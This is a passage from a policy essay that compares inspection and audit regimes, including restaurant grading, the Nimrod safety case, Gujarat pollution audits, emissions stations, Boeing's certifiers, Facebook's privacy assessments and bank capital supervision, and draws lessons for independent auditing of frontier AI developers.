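Their review found that ongoing methods, such as peer review and monitoring, seemed to work better than audits or appeals after a decision, but the benefits of monitoring often faded, especially when managers stopped taking it seriously. Publishing inspection results can also have drawbacks. When New York and San Diego began grading restaurants publicly, inspectors spent more time on disputes over grades and less on serious health hazards. An auditor of AI developers could face the same problem if a bad verdict were damaging enough for the developer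 to contest every detail.

AI auditors could copy the King County method fairly easily. Two teams could independently assess the same safeguards, compare their conclusions, and publish guidance where they differed. This would cost more than a single audit, and there may not be enough qualified people to do it for every release. But even occasional double assessments would show developers and regulators how much the verdict depends on the auditor.

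### The Nimrod safety case

Restaurant inspectors go into the kitchen, but in aviation and some other industries, much of an auditor's work is judging a *safety case*, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. A safety case can cover dangers that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee, but only if someone competent reads it sceptically.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that was full of errors and missed the key dangers. He thought a good safety case could have prevented the accident.

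The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up the safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, so a lack of time can't be the whole explanation. Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for 30 years. They used the safety case to document what they already believed, when they should have been looking for reasons to doubt it.

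The ministry then accepted BAE's work with little review or challenge, as Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts. Haddon-Cave criticised both the ministry and QinetiQ, the outside adviser, for failing to ask intelligent questions. The ministry's project team had left the task to a relatively junior person without proper supervision and had not read BAE's reports carefully. Both organisations had a formal role, and the ministry, as the customer, had every reason to want a safe aircraft, but neither stopped a bad argument from passing.

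Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* also lists several faults that Haddon-Cave considered common in safety cases. In his view, companies write safety cases to reach the answer they want, without involving the people who operate the equipment. Auditors tend to check how a company produced the document and pay too little attention to whether its conclusions are right. This kind of check is easy to game, because a company can hold every meeting and sign every form without finding any hazards.

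One disaster can't show how often safety cases fail, because the ones that work don't lead to public inquiries. Haddon-Cave also blamed wider problems in the ministry, including financial pressure and cuts, which would have weakened almost any system of inspection. But his review does show how easily an assumption that a system is safe can survive an expensive assessment. Anthropic's reports explaining why its safeguards are good enough are similar to safety cases. A reader who concludes that the next model probably won't cause a catastrophe because earlier ones didn't would be making much the same mistake as the people who assessed the Nimrod.

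### When discretion helped

Discretion worked best when inspectors understood what they were inspecting. Experienced nurses could recognise neglect that a procedure did not mention, and Gujarat's board sent engineers and scientists to inspect factories. But expertise was not enough in the Nimrod case, where specialist organisations failed to use what they knew.

The successful inspectors also had information that the people writing the rules could not have had. No legislator in Canberra knew whether the residents of a particular home liked their food, and no rule could list Gujarat's dirtiest factories in advance. An auditor of an AI developer will find such information harder to get, because the developer controls access to its unreleased models and internal decisions. Without that access, even an expert who is free to decide what to examine can choose only from what the developer is willing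 to show.

Someone also has to check the inspectors' judgements. Australian teams had to defend their ratings to the home's managers, and if a home appealed against enforcement action, a review panel received the worksheets listing the evidence on each standard. King County's inspectors had to explain their scores to a colleague who had just seen the same kitchen. These checks still let inspectors use their judgement, but made carelessness or timidity easier to notice.

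New York's restaurant inspectors could see the kitchens for themselves and presumably knew the health code well, but some used their discretion to extort money from the restaurants they were supposed to inspect. In 1988 and 1989, 46 current and former staff members pleaded guilty to extortion or were convicted of it, at a time when the city had only 70 inspectors.

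## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Those New York inspectors had to break the law to profit from their verdicts, but an auditor paid by its client can profit legally, because a lenient report helps it keep the client. The temptation is greatest under a vague standard, which lets the auditor favour the client without writing anything a critic could prove false.

Suppose an auditor earns 200 a year from a client and would lose the next five years' work, worth 1,000, if it reported that the client had failed. Its licence to audit is worth 20,000. If the standard is a numerical limit and the auditor records a false reading, someone may measure again and expose it. With a 10 percent chance of losing the licence, the expected loss is 2,000, more than the 1,000 from the client, so the auditor does better to tell the truth. If the standard asks for "adequate" safeguards, the auditor can call weak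 ones adequate, and a critic would have to show that no competent person could have thought so. If that cuts the chance of losing the licence to 2 percent, the expected loss is 400, so the auditor passes the client.

### The Gujarat auditors

Even a numerical limit does little good if nobody repeats the measurement. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) showed this in Gujarat. The researchers ran the study at the same time as their inspection experiment and with the same pollution board.

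3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) traces the state's audit system to a 1995 lawsuit by farmers against the government over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by ordering private audits of polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, although the system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for an inaccurate report.

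Properly measuring the pollution from a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid an average of 24,000 for an audit, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. The legal limits on pollution stayed the same for all plants. Each of the 233 plants got a randomly chosen auditor, whom the researchers paid 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter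 received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of the plants under the old arrangement, whose auditors had no warning.

| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Airborne particle readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings that re-checks found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

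Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit on airborne particles, while the re-checks found that 59 percent of plants exceeded it. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditors still made up some readings, and placed far more plants just below the limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it) than belonged there.

Several audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit under the new arrangement, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. Some psychologists argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Even if they are right, different incentives can greatly change what auditors report.

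The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The average depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Honest audits changed the behaviour of the plants most likely to face penalties. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases when it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases when the plant was less than 50 percent over.

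The researchers tested the parts of the package together, so they could not say how much each contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. If nobody re-checked the readings, an auditor could accept higher pay and keep reporting as before, and re-checks would achieve less if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

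Gujarat later adopted only some of the package. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. But 3ie found that by 2019 the board had not begun on-site re-checks, and its officials were reading the reports instead. Officials can't easily tell an invented number from a real one by reading a report, so the state may have left out the part that kept the assigned auditors honest.

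Re-checking an AI audit would be harder. The colleges could show that a reading was wrong because there was a true amount of pollution to measure, but if a second team disagrees with the first about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, either may be right. Re-checks could still catch an auditor that reported tests it never ran, or one whose verdicts were regularly more lenient than those of others who had seen the same evidence.

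### Inspection stations and their rivals

A firm that chooses its own auditor has more power when there are more to choose from. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations in New York State. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not attract drivers by charging less. Most stations also did repairs, which were worth far more than the test. Drivers were 11 percent less likely to return the next year to a station that had failed their vehicle.

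Each extra rival within 0.2 miles of a testing station raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so with each extra rival, about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The effect shrank with each further rival but continued up to about the sixth. New stations, which had few regular customers, were the most likely to respond to competition by being lenient.

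Busy areas might have cleaner cars, or mechanics there might learn tricks from their neighbours. Bennett and colleagues therefore accounted for each car's make, model, age, mileage and area. They also looked at stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, and have no customers to lose. Those stations did not become more lenient when others were nearby.

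Competition weakened inspections most where the test was easiest to manipulate. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also resets the car's self-checks, which take many miles of driving to complete. New York allowed cars built in 2000 or earlier to pass with two unfinished self-checks and newer cars to pass with one. In a University of California study, half of the faulty cars could pass after a reset if two unfinished checks were allowed, and allowing only one halved that share. In New York, competition from nearby rivals raised pass rates significantly more among the older cars.

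The older tailpipe test gave inspectors more discretion, because they could stop or repeat any test they thought was inaccurate. Pierce and Snyder point out in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* that this can prevent unfair failures but also lets an inspector retest a marginal car until it passes. They found that when the state they studied tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed straight away. Few owners could have repaired their cars that quickly, so the stricter limit probably improved air quality much less than it appeared to.

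Officials could reduce the problem by not letting companies choose their own auditors. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found that car inspection stations in Chile began misreporting as soon as they had to compete. Giving each local market to a single operator lowered approval rates and emissions without making the service worse. Companies could still compete for the contract, but the winner did not risk losing customers to a rival when it failed a car.

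### Who finds more faults in factories

A company that buys from a factory may want an accurate audit even if the factory does not. Global clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check their suppliers' working conditions, partly to protect their own reputations. Audits can still be disastrously wrong. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits.

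Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The average audit found 6.5 violations.

| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
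| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Best-trained member had taken seven more courses | About one more per audit |

The researchers compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for later audits tending to find fewer violations. More experienced teams also reported more violations, though each additional year added less. A graduate degree made no clear difference, so the company's own courses in skills such as spotting a faked payroll seem to have been more useful.

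Nobody re-checked these audits the way the colleges did in Gujarat, so a higher count of faults may be more accurate or may reflect a stricter attitude to trivial ones. The effect of payment is also modest, possibly because the buyer usually decided who paid and was going to read the report. A factory that could replace its auditor would have more influence over the result.

An audit team that returns to the same AI developer will work faster and may know where the weak points are, but it may also start to accept the developer's explanations too easily. The audit company could keep a few experienced people on the team and replace the others for each audit.

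### Boeing's certifiers

Some certifiers are even closer to the firm than a paid outside auditor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft makers approve parts of a design on its behalf. Boeing, for example, pays the employees who certify its work, but they must act for the regulator when they do so.

Boeing employees who represented the FAA approved much of the 737 MAX, which crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Investigators for a US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software acting unexpectedly, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Several of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the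 test, but the investigators found no sign that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the certifying employees who responded had perceived possible "undue pressure".

An independent certifier might also have missed the danger. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and FAA staff had not understood how much the software could do. But the employees who knew about the simulator test already had the information an outsider would have needed to find.

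At the end of 2020, Congress responded by giving the FAA more control over who could hold these posts and forbidding managers to interfere with their work. An expert panel appointed by the FAA concluded in February 2024 that Boeing could still retaliate against employees in these posts through their salaries and their ranking for layoffs. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million. It said one reason was that a Boeing employee had pressed one of these employees to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards so that the company could deliver it on time.

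Even so, the FAA has kept the arrangement. In 2019 it took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. But it renewed Boeing's broader authority for three years from June 2025, and that September it began letting Boeing issue final certificates for both models again, taking alternate weeks with FAA inspectors. If the inspectors find many more faults in their weeks than Boeing's employees find in theirs, the FAA will have good evidence that Boeing's employees are more lenient.

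### Facebook's privacy assessments

Facebook's case shows how an assessor paid by its client can apply a vague standard without obviously breaking any rule. In 2011 the company settled US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. It agreed to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an outside professional assess the program every two years for 20 years. Facebook selected and paid the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments, with the FTC's approval.

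PwC found that Facebook's privacy controls worked well enough in the two years to February 2017 to give "reasonable assurance" of protection. During those two years, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained users' data without their consent. Facebook later said that up to 87 million people might have been affected.

PwC could reach its verdict honestly because it started from the controls that Facebook's managers said they had put in place. An assessor who starts from a company's own list can truthfully report that every control on it is operating, even if data is escaping through a gap that none of them covers. "Reasonable assurance" also allows for some failures, so one scandal doesn't prove the verdict wrong.

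In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and changed the assessor's job. The assessor must now collect and test its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers say. The FTC can remove the assessor, but Facebook still pays for the assessments. In 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme. The new programme was also more demanding than the old one, so stricter assessment may be only part of the reason the assessor found these problems.

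### Licensed verifiers for AI

Several proposals for AI would create a new industry of private auditors. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes one called "regulatory markets", which Gillian Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government sets an outcome, such as that a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It then licenses private regulators, which turn that goal into technical requirements and tests. Each developer chooses and pays one of these regulators.

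Hadfield argues that governments know too little to write the requirements, because the companies that build advanced models have most of the knowledge about them. But if developers write their own requirements, private companies decide how much risk the public should bear. Licensed regulators could attract investment and expertise, while the government would keep control over the goal.

Dean Ball has proposed a similar system of "private governance", and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation for "independent verification organizations". Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* emphasises that the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard would be separate. In Fathom's version, developers volunteer for verification and gain a mark of trust and more legal certainty. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a supporter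 compares the process to an independent crash test, which would examine the product rather than whether the company had kept its word.

The comparison with crash tests leaves out the fact that carmakers do not choose among competing laboratories for their safety rating. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues for licensed verifiers by pointing out that Boeing would not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural problem could fly. Boeing's history suggests that adding another decision-maker helps only if that person can say no without suffering for it.

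AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also published, makes this objection. Under the main proposals, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. The essay describes how far the idea has travelled:

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers.
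- Connecticut has created a pilot under which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability.
- A California bill that would have given certified developers a shield against lawsuits failed in the 2026 session.

(Illinois has separately given developers a duty to undergo audits.)

Hadfield would use licensing to deter verifiers from being lenient. Verifiers would have to keep showing the government that their methods achieve the outcome it set, and one that did badly could lose its business. This could work well for self-driving cars, because officials can compare their accident rates with those of human drivers. It is much less convincing for biological weapons. If no attack happens, officials can't tell whether the verifier was strict or the public was lucky. They would have to judge the verifier's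 methods instead, which takes expertise the proposal assumes they lack.

The small number of developers adds to the pressure on verifiers to be lenient. A New York garage that fails one car loses one customer, but a verifier that fails one of about a dozen frontier developers may lose a large part of its income. Other developers might also notice its strictness and hire someone else.

Legislators could keep the licensed verifiers but no longer let developers choose their own. A public body could assign each developer a verifier, set the fee, collect it from the developer and send a second team to re-check some of the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as a verifier would with a frontier developer. With only a few qualified verifiers, some of which may already consult for the companies, the public body might struggle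 to find one with no conflict of interest. It could still prevent a developer from dismissing a verifier after a bad report.

### Putting an insurer's money at risk

LawAI's preferred alternative is to require developers to carry liability insurance. A verifier earns the same fee whether or not its judgement is right, but an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the damage. Suppose an insurer covers up to $1 billion of harm. If it thinks the chance of a full claim is 1 percent a year when it is really 3 percent, it will expect to pay an average of $10 million a year but will actually pay an average of $30 million. This gives it a good reason to send its own experts to inspect the developer's safeguards, and to charge less if they are strong.

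Developers would still choose their insurers and could look for the most lenient one. But a lenient insurer would lose money if it set its prices too low, whereas a garage that passes dirty cars never pays for the damage their pollution does. Insurers might also encourage audits where no law requires them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief who now runs a nonprofit that promotes audits, told Fortune (2026) that pressure for audits could come from insurers and from large businesses that buy AI models.

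Car insurance is an encouraging precedent. Insurers fund IIHS, whose crash tests led carmakers to strengthen dozens of models. Because insurers pay for crashes every day, they can check their own claims to see whether better-rated cars cost them less. No insurer has comparable records of AI catastrophes, and an insurer pricing that risk would rely heavily on the judgement of the same small group of experts whom verifiers would hire.

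Insurers also have trouble monitoring their clients. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers cannot tell which models a client runs, how it manages them or whether the safeguards it describes exist. Clients may then become careless once they are insured, and the riskiest may be the most eager to buy insurance. CSIS adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the checks that would have let insurers make clients safer instead of just charging them for the risk. A law could give insurers a right to inspect frontier developers, but insurers would still have to build the expertise to use it.

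An insurer also cares about the claims it may have to pay, which can be much smaller than the harm. If the victims of an attack can't prove that a better filter would have stopped it, the insurer may owe them nothing. Its contract limits its losses too. If the law requires $1 billion of cover and a catastrophe would cause $100 billion of damage, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $99 billion. Legislators could require more cover, but insurers might then refuse to offer it, which would amount to a ban on the developer's work. Mandatory insurance is therefore more promising for harms that are fairly common and easy to trace, such as fraud committed with a model's help, than for the rare disasters that most worry supporters of AI safety standards.

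## Bank supervision: gameable risk models and examiners with wide discretion

A bank's capital is roughly the money its owners have put in plus the profits they have left there. If borrowers default, the owners lose this money before depositors lose anything. Owners usually want to hold less capital than is safe for everyone else, so regulators set a minimum. Regulators also send examiners to judge whether the bank is well run. Banks have gamed the minimum, and examiners have applied some very vague standards, so bank supervision has a long record on both issues in the dispute over AI standards.

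### Letting banks estimate their own risk

The first international agreement on bank capital, Basel I (1988), sorted loans into a few broad categories. A bank had to hold capital worth 8 percent of a loan to a company, whether the company was thriving or nearly bankrupt. This gave banks a reason to prefer lending to riskier companies, because those loans earned more interest and required no extra capital.

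Basel II (2004) tried to fix this by letting a bank use its own risk models, if its supervisor approved them. The bank estimates how likely a borrower is to default within a year. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default and what share of that the bank would lose. A formula then turns the estimates into a capital requirement.

The table applies the formula to a €100 million loan to a large company, assuming that the loan matures in two and a half years and that the bank would lose 45 percent of it if the company defaulted.

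| Bank's estimate of the yearly chance of default | Capital under Basel II | Capital under Basel I |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | €5.6 million | €8 million |
| 1% | €7.4 million | €8 million |
| 2% | €9.2 million | €8 million |

A bank that lowers its estimate of a borrower's chance of default from 1 percent to 0.5 percent needs about a quarter less capital, although the borrower is no safer. Gaming can even leave a bank with less capital than the cruder Basel I agreement required. If the true chance of default is 2 percent and the bank reports 1 percent, it holds €7.4 million. An honest estimate would have required €9.2 million, and Basel I €8 million.

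A supervisor can't easily prove that a bank's estimate of default risk is too low. A bank with 200 loans, each with a 1 percent chance of default, should expect two defaults a year. But even if the loans default independently, it will have at most one default in about two years out of five. A bank that claimed a default rate of 0.5 percent would look right in those years.

### What the loans revealed

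In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used Germany's staged introduction of internal risk models to compare loans under the new system with loans under fixed risk weights. They found that banks systematically understated risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In a working-paper version, they reported actual default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points above the banks' estimates. Loans under the model-based system defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under fixed weights, yet banks had to hold significantly less capital against them.

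Honest forecasting errors could explain some of this, especially because a financial crisis began soon after the change. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans made under internal models, so the people who set the rates apparently knew about risks that the official estimates left out.

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each estimates the chance that the borrower will default. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that banks with less capital gave lower estimates. The pattern remained when the study allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as a generally optimistic model. It was strongest for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves the bank more or is harder to challenge. An earlier version of the study found that the gap across a whole portfolio could reach one percentage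 point.

This method doesn't require anyone to know the true risk. A regulator could copy it for AI by asking several teams to estimate the danger from the same model, then checking whether the developer's estimate is usually the lowest. The German result suggests also comparing what a firm tells its regulator with what it assumes when its own money is at stake.

### How much of the requirement survived

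The gaming suggests that the capital requirements constrained banks. A bank with plenty of capital gains little from a low risk estimate, and Plosser and Santos found the lowest estimates at banks that were short of capital. Gaming also left much of the requirement on each loan in place. In the example above, reporting a risk of 1 percent instead of 2 percent cuts the required capital by a fifth.

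Neither study compared these banks with banks that had no capital requirement, so neither can measure the requirement's full effect. But the model-based rules compared poorly with fixed risk weights. In a summary of their research, Behn and colleagues conclude that financial institutions' total credit risk rose, although the reform was meant to reduce it, and recommend simpler, more transparent rules. Large banks, which were better able to use the models, gained at the expense of small ones.

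Regulators can limit gaming by adding a second requirement that the firm can't influence as easily. The largest US banks must calculate their required capital twice, once with standard weights and once with their own models, and meet the stricter result, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Once the standard calculation is the stricter one, a lower estimate from the bank's own models doesn't reduce the capital it must hold. In March 2026, US regulators proposed going further and removing internal models for credit risk altogether (RegAlert, *Regulatory Capital Rule*, 2026).

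Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, see advantages in a leverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold capital equal to a set share of everything it owns, regardless of risk. Under a 3 percent ratio, a €100 million loan requires €3 million of capital, whoever the borrower is. A bank can't lower that figure by adjusting a model, but it has a reason to swap safe loans for risky ones, so the ratio works better alongside a risk-based requirement than in place of one. A frontier AI developer could likewise face a minimum level of security that applied regardless of its own test results.

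### Two examiners, one bank

In the United States, examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity, and sensitivity to market risk, then give it an overall rating. A bad rating brings closer supervision and can lead to restrictions on what the bank may do.

Many banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, which by law take turns examining them at fixed intervals. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used this rotation to compare how the two applied identical rules to the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Because the rotation was fixed, the difference could not have come from federal examiners visiting worse banks.

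In a 2012 version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues found that banks reported more bad loans, lower returns and higher capital ratios under federal examiners. Since a change of examiner doesn't itself make loans go bad, the stricter federal examiners were probably getting banks to admit to losses they already had. Banks also knew whose turn it was to examine them next, which removed some of the uncertainty that might have kept them careful.

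The banks' later performance helps show whether state or federal examiners were right, which the difference between them can't show by itself. Agarwal and colleagues found that the more lenient a state examiner had been towards a bank, the more likely that bank was to get into severe trouble later. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors sent the researchers a response to the study (CSBS 2012). Some suspicion of the result was reasonable, because two of the four researchers worked for Federal Reserve Banks, which supply some of the federal examiners. But any loyalty to their employers would not explain why the leniently rated banks later did worse.

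The researchers found no support for the theory that state examiners were corrupt or hoping for jobs at the banks. State supervisors seemed to care more about the local economy, and differences in staff and money also mattered. A government that hosts a frontier developer might be lenient for similar reasons, even if its auditors were honest and well protected from the company.

### When the examiners left

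In 1983 US officials moved a regional body that supervised savings and loan institutions, which mainly lend for housing, from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its staff refused to go. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports that 37 of the 48 people in the supervision department left, and most of those who stayed were junior administrators. Two field agents had to cover almost 500 institutions across 550,000 square miles.

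*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compares institutions in the region that lost examiners with similar ones in regions that kept them. The written rules were the same in both and had not changed. Institutions with less supervision made riskier loans, grew faster, relied more on low-quality capital and were more likely to fail. Their failures also cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent institutions.

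In 1986 officials brought in 250 examiners and supervisors from other regions for six weeks of intensive inspections. Kandrac and Schlusche report in a 2017 version of the study that the additional risk-taking then stopped. The timing suggests that the inspections stopped it but doesn't prove it, because oil prices collapsed the same year and the region included Texas. The comparison with other regions is stronger evidence, and it comes unusually close to measuring what supervision adds to a written standard.

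Less extreme differences in supervision also seem to matter. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors because of their rank, with similar banks elsewhere. The more closely supervised banks had safer loans and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

The experience of bank supervision suggests that a legislature could pass a demanding AI safety law and then lose most of its effect by hiring too few examiners or putting their office somewhere people won't move to.

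### Failing a bank that had enough capital

After the 2007–09 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, began testing each year whether large banks could survive a hypothetical severe recession. A bank could fail if its projected capital fell too low. The Fed could also fail a bank that had enough capital by raising a "qualitative objection" over poor risk management or operational failures. A bank that failed had to change its plans for paying dividends and buying back shares. Most of the banks that failed did so on qualitative grounds, according to Oman Observer's *Fed scraps ‘qualitative’ test for US banks in 2019 stress tests*.

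The best-known case was Citigroup, which failed in 2014 because the Fed doubted its ability to forecast losses in large parts of its global business. Citigroup was barred from raising its dividend, reworked its planning and passed the next year. The US arm of the Spanish bank Santander failed three years in a row, from 2014 to 2016, and Deutsche Bank's US arm failed in 2015, 2016 and 2018. Citigroup therefore responded much faster than the other two banks to the same vague standard and public penalty.

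In March 2019 the Fed voted 4–1 to stop using the qualitative objection against most large banks immediately and to end it almost entirely by 2021. The Fed cited improvements in the banks' planning, according to Reg Report's *For 13 big financial firms, Fed won't use 'qualitative objection'* (2019). Banks had long complained that the tests were burdensome and opaque. Digital Finance Analytics' *US Bank Disclosure Reduced Again* reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's thought the change was bad for the banks' creditors, because the public would learn less about how well banks managed risk and managers would have less incentive to improve.

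If the threat of public failure produced banks' improvements, they might fade without it, which weakens the Fed's case for citing those improvements as a reason to remove the threat. The Fed reported in its 2019 results that a few banks still had weaknesses after several years of these assessments. It could still criticise them through ordinary examinations, but those are mostly confidential, so a bank would no longer have to explain a failure to its shareholders.

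An official with this much discretion might also have favoured powerful banks. Stress tests were complex and opaque, so it seemed plausible that the banks had captured the process. Schneider, Strahan and Yang (2023), in *Bank Stress Testing*, looked for signs of capture and concluded, with some reservations, that the tests had served the public interest.

### Should banks see the test?

The Fed calculates each bank's losses with its own models, and for years it described them only in broad terms. If banks can see the models, they can buy assets whose risks the models underestimate. But secrecy also has a drawback, which Leitner and Williams (2023) set out mathematically in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*.

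Suppose a bank could earn 2 by lending to shipping companies, but failing the Fed's stress test would cost it 10. The Fed's model is equally likely to be strict or lenient about shipping loans. If the Fed publishes a lenient model, the bank lends freely, even where the loans are riskier than the model assumes. If the Fed keeps the model secret, a bank that lends has a 50 percent chance of failing. That expected cost of 5 exceeds the gain of 2, so the bank makes no shipping loans, even though some would have been good for the economy.

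The Fed could keep the model secret and make the test easier. If the chance of failing fell to 10 percent, the expected cost would be 1 and the bank would lend. Leitner and Williams show that this solves the problem of too little lending, but that some disclosure may still be better, for instance when a shortage of capital would do little damage. Secret tests of AI models could similarly lead a developer to block harmless uses because it can't tell what the tester will accept. Whether that matters depends on how valuable those uses are and how much harm a failure would do.

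The Fed has steadily disclosed more about its stress-test models. In 2019 it began publishing some equations and showing how the models treated hypothetical loans, though Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) notes that it still did not reveal the models fully. Banking groups sued the Fed in December 2024, and in October 2025 it sought public comment on its models and the scenarios for the next test.

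Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, expects disclosure of the stress-test models to make the tests fairer and more effective. Michael Barr, her predecessor, thinks the models will become outdated, banks will game the tests and capital will fall, according to Hintze (2026). In February 2026 the Fed froze banks' stress-test capital requirements until 2027 so it could first consider comments on the models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, called the frozen levels outdated and said the stagnation he had predicted was already happening.

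The freeze didn't necessarily favour the banks. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' total capital fell in the June 2026 test by the smallest amount since the Fed reformed the system in 2020, so new requirements based on that test might have been lower. But they would at least have reflected the risks the banks were taking in 2026.

On 30 September 2026 the Fed adopted the changes to its stress tests by 6 votes to 1, with Barr opposed. It will now seek comments on the scenarios every year and on major changes to the models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's results over two years. The Fed estimates that yearly swings in capital requirements will fall by about half, with little effect on their overall level, according to a Chinese news report on the vote (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). Banking groups say that public comment makes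 the tests more accurate and helps banks plan. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks the tests have become too hollow to set capital requirements. He would instead use them flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

Appel's suggestion would separate two jobs that now interfere with each other. Banks can reasonably demand to know how officials calculate a number that costs them billions, but they have a weaker claim to see questions in advance when those questions are meant to find what the banks have overlooked.

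### New limits on examiners

Since 1966 US regulators have been able to order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice", a phrase that Congress never defined. For less serious problems, examiners send the bank's board a "matter requiring attention", which the bank must correct. In October 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed to limit both powers. Their final rule took effect on 2 November 2026. The Fed, the third federal bank regulator, did not join them, but it adopted comparable limits through guidance, as Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) explains.

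| Examiner's action | What the OCC and FDIC now require | What the Fed now requires |
|---|---|---|
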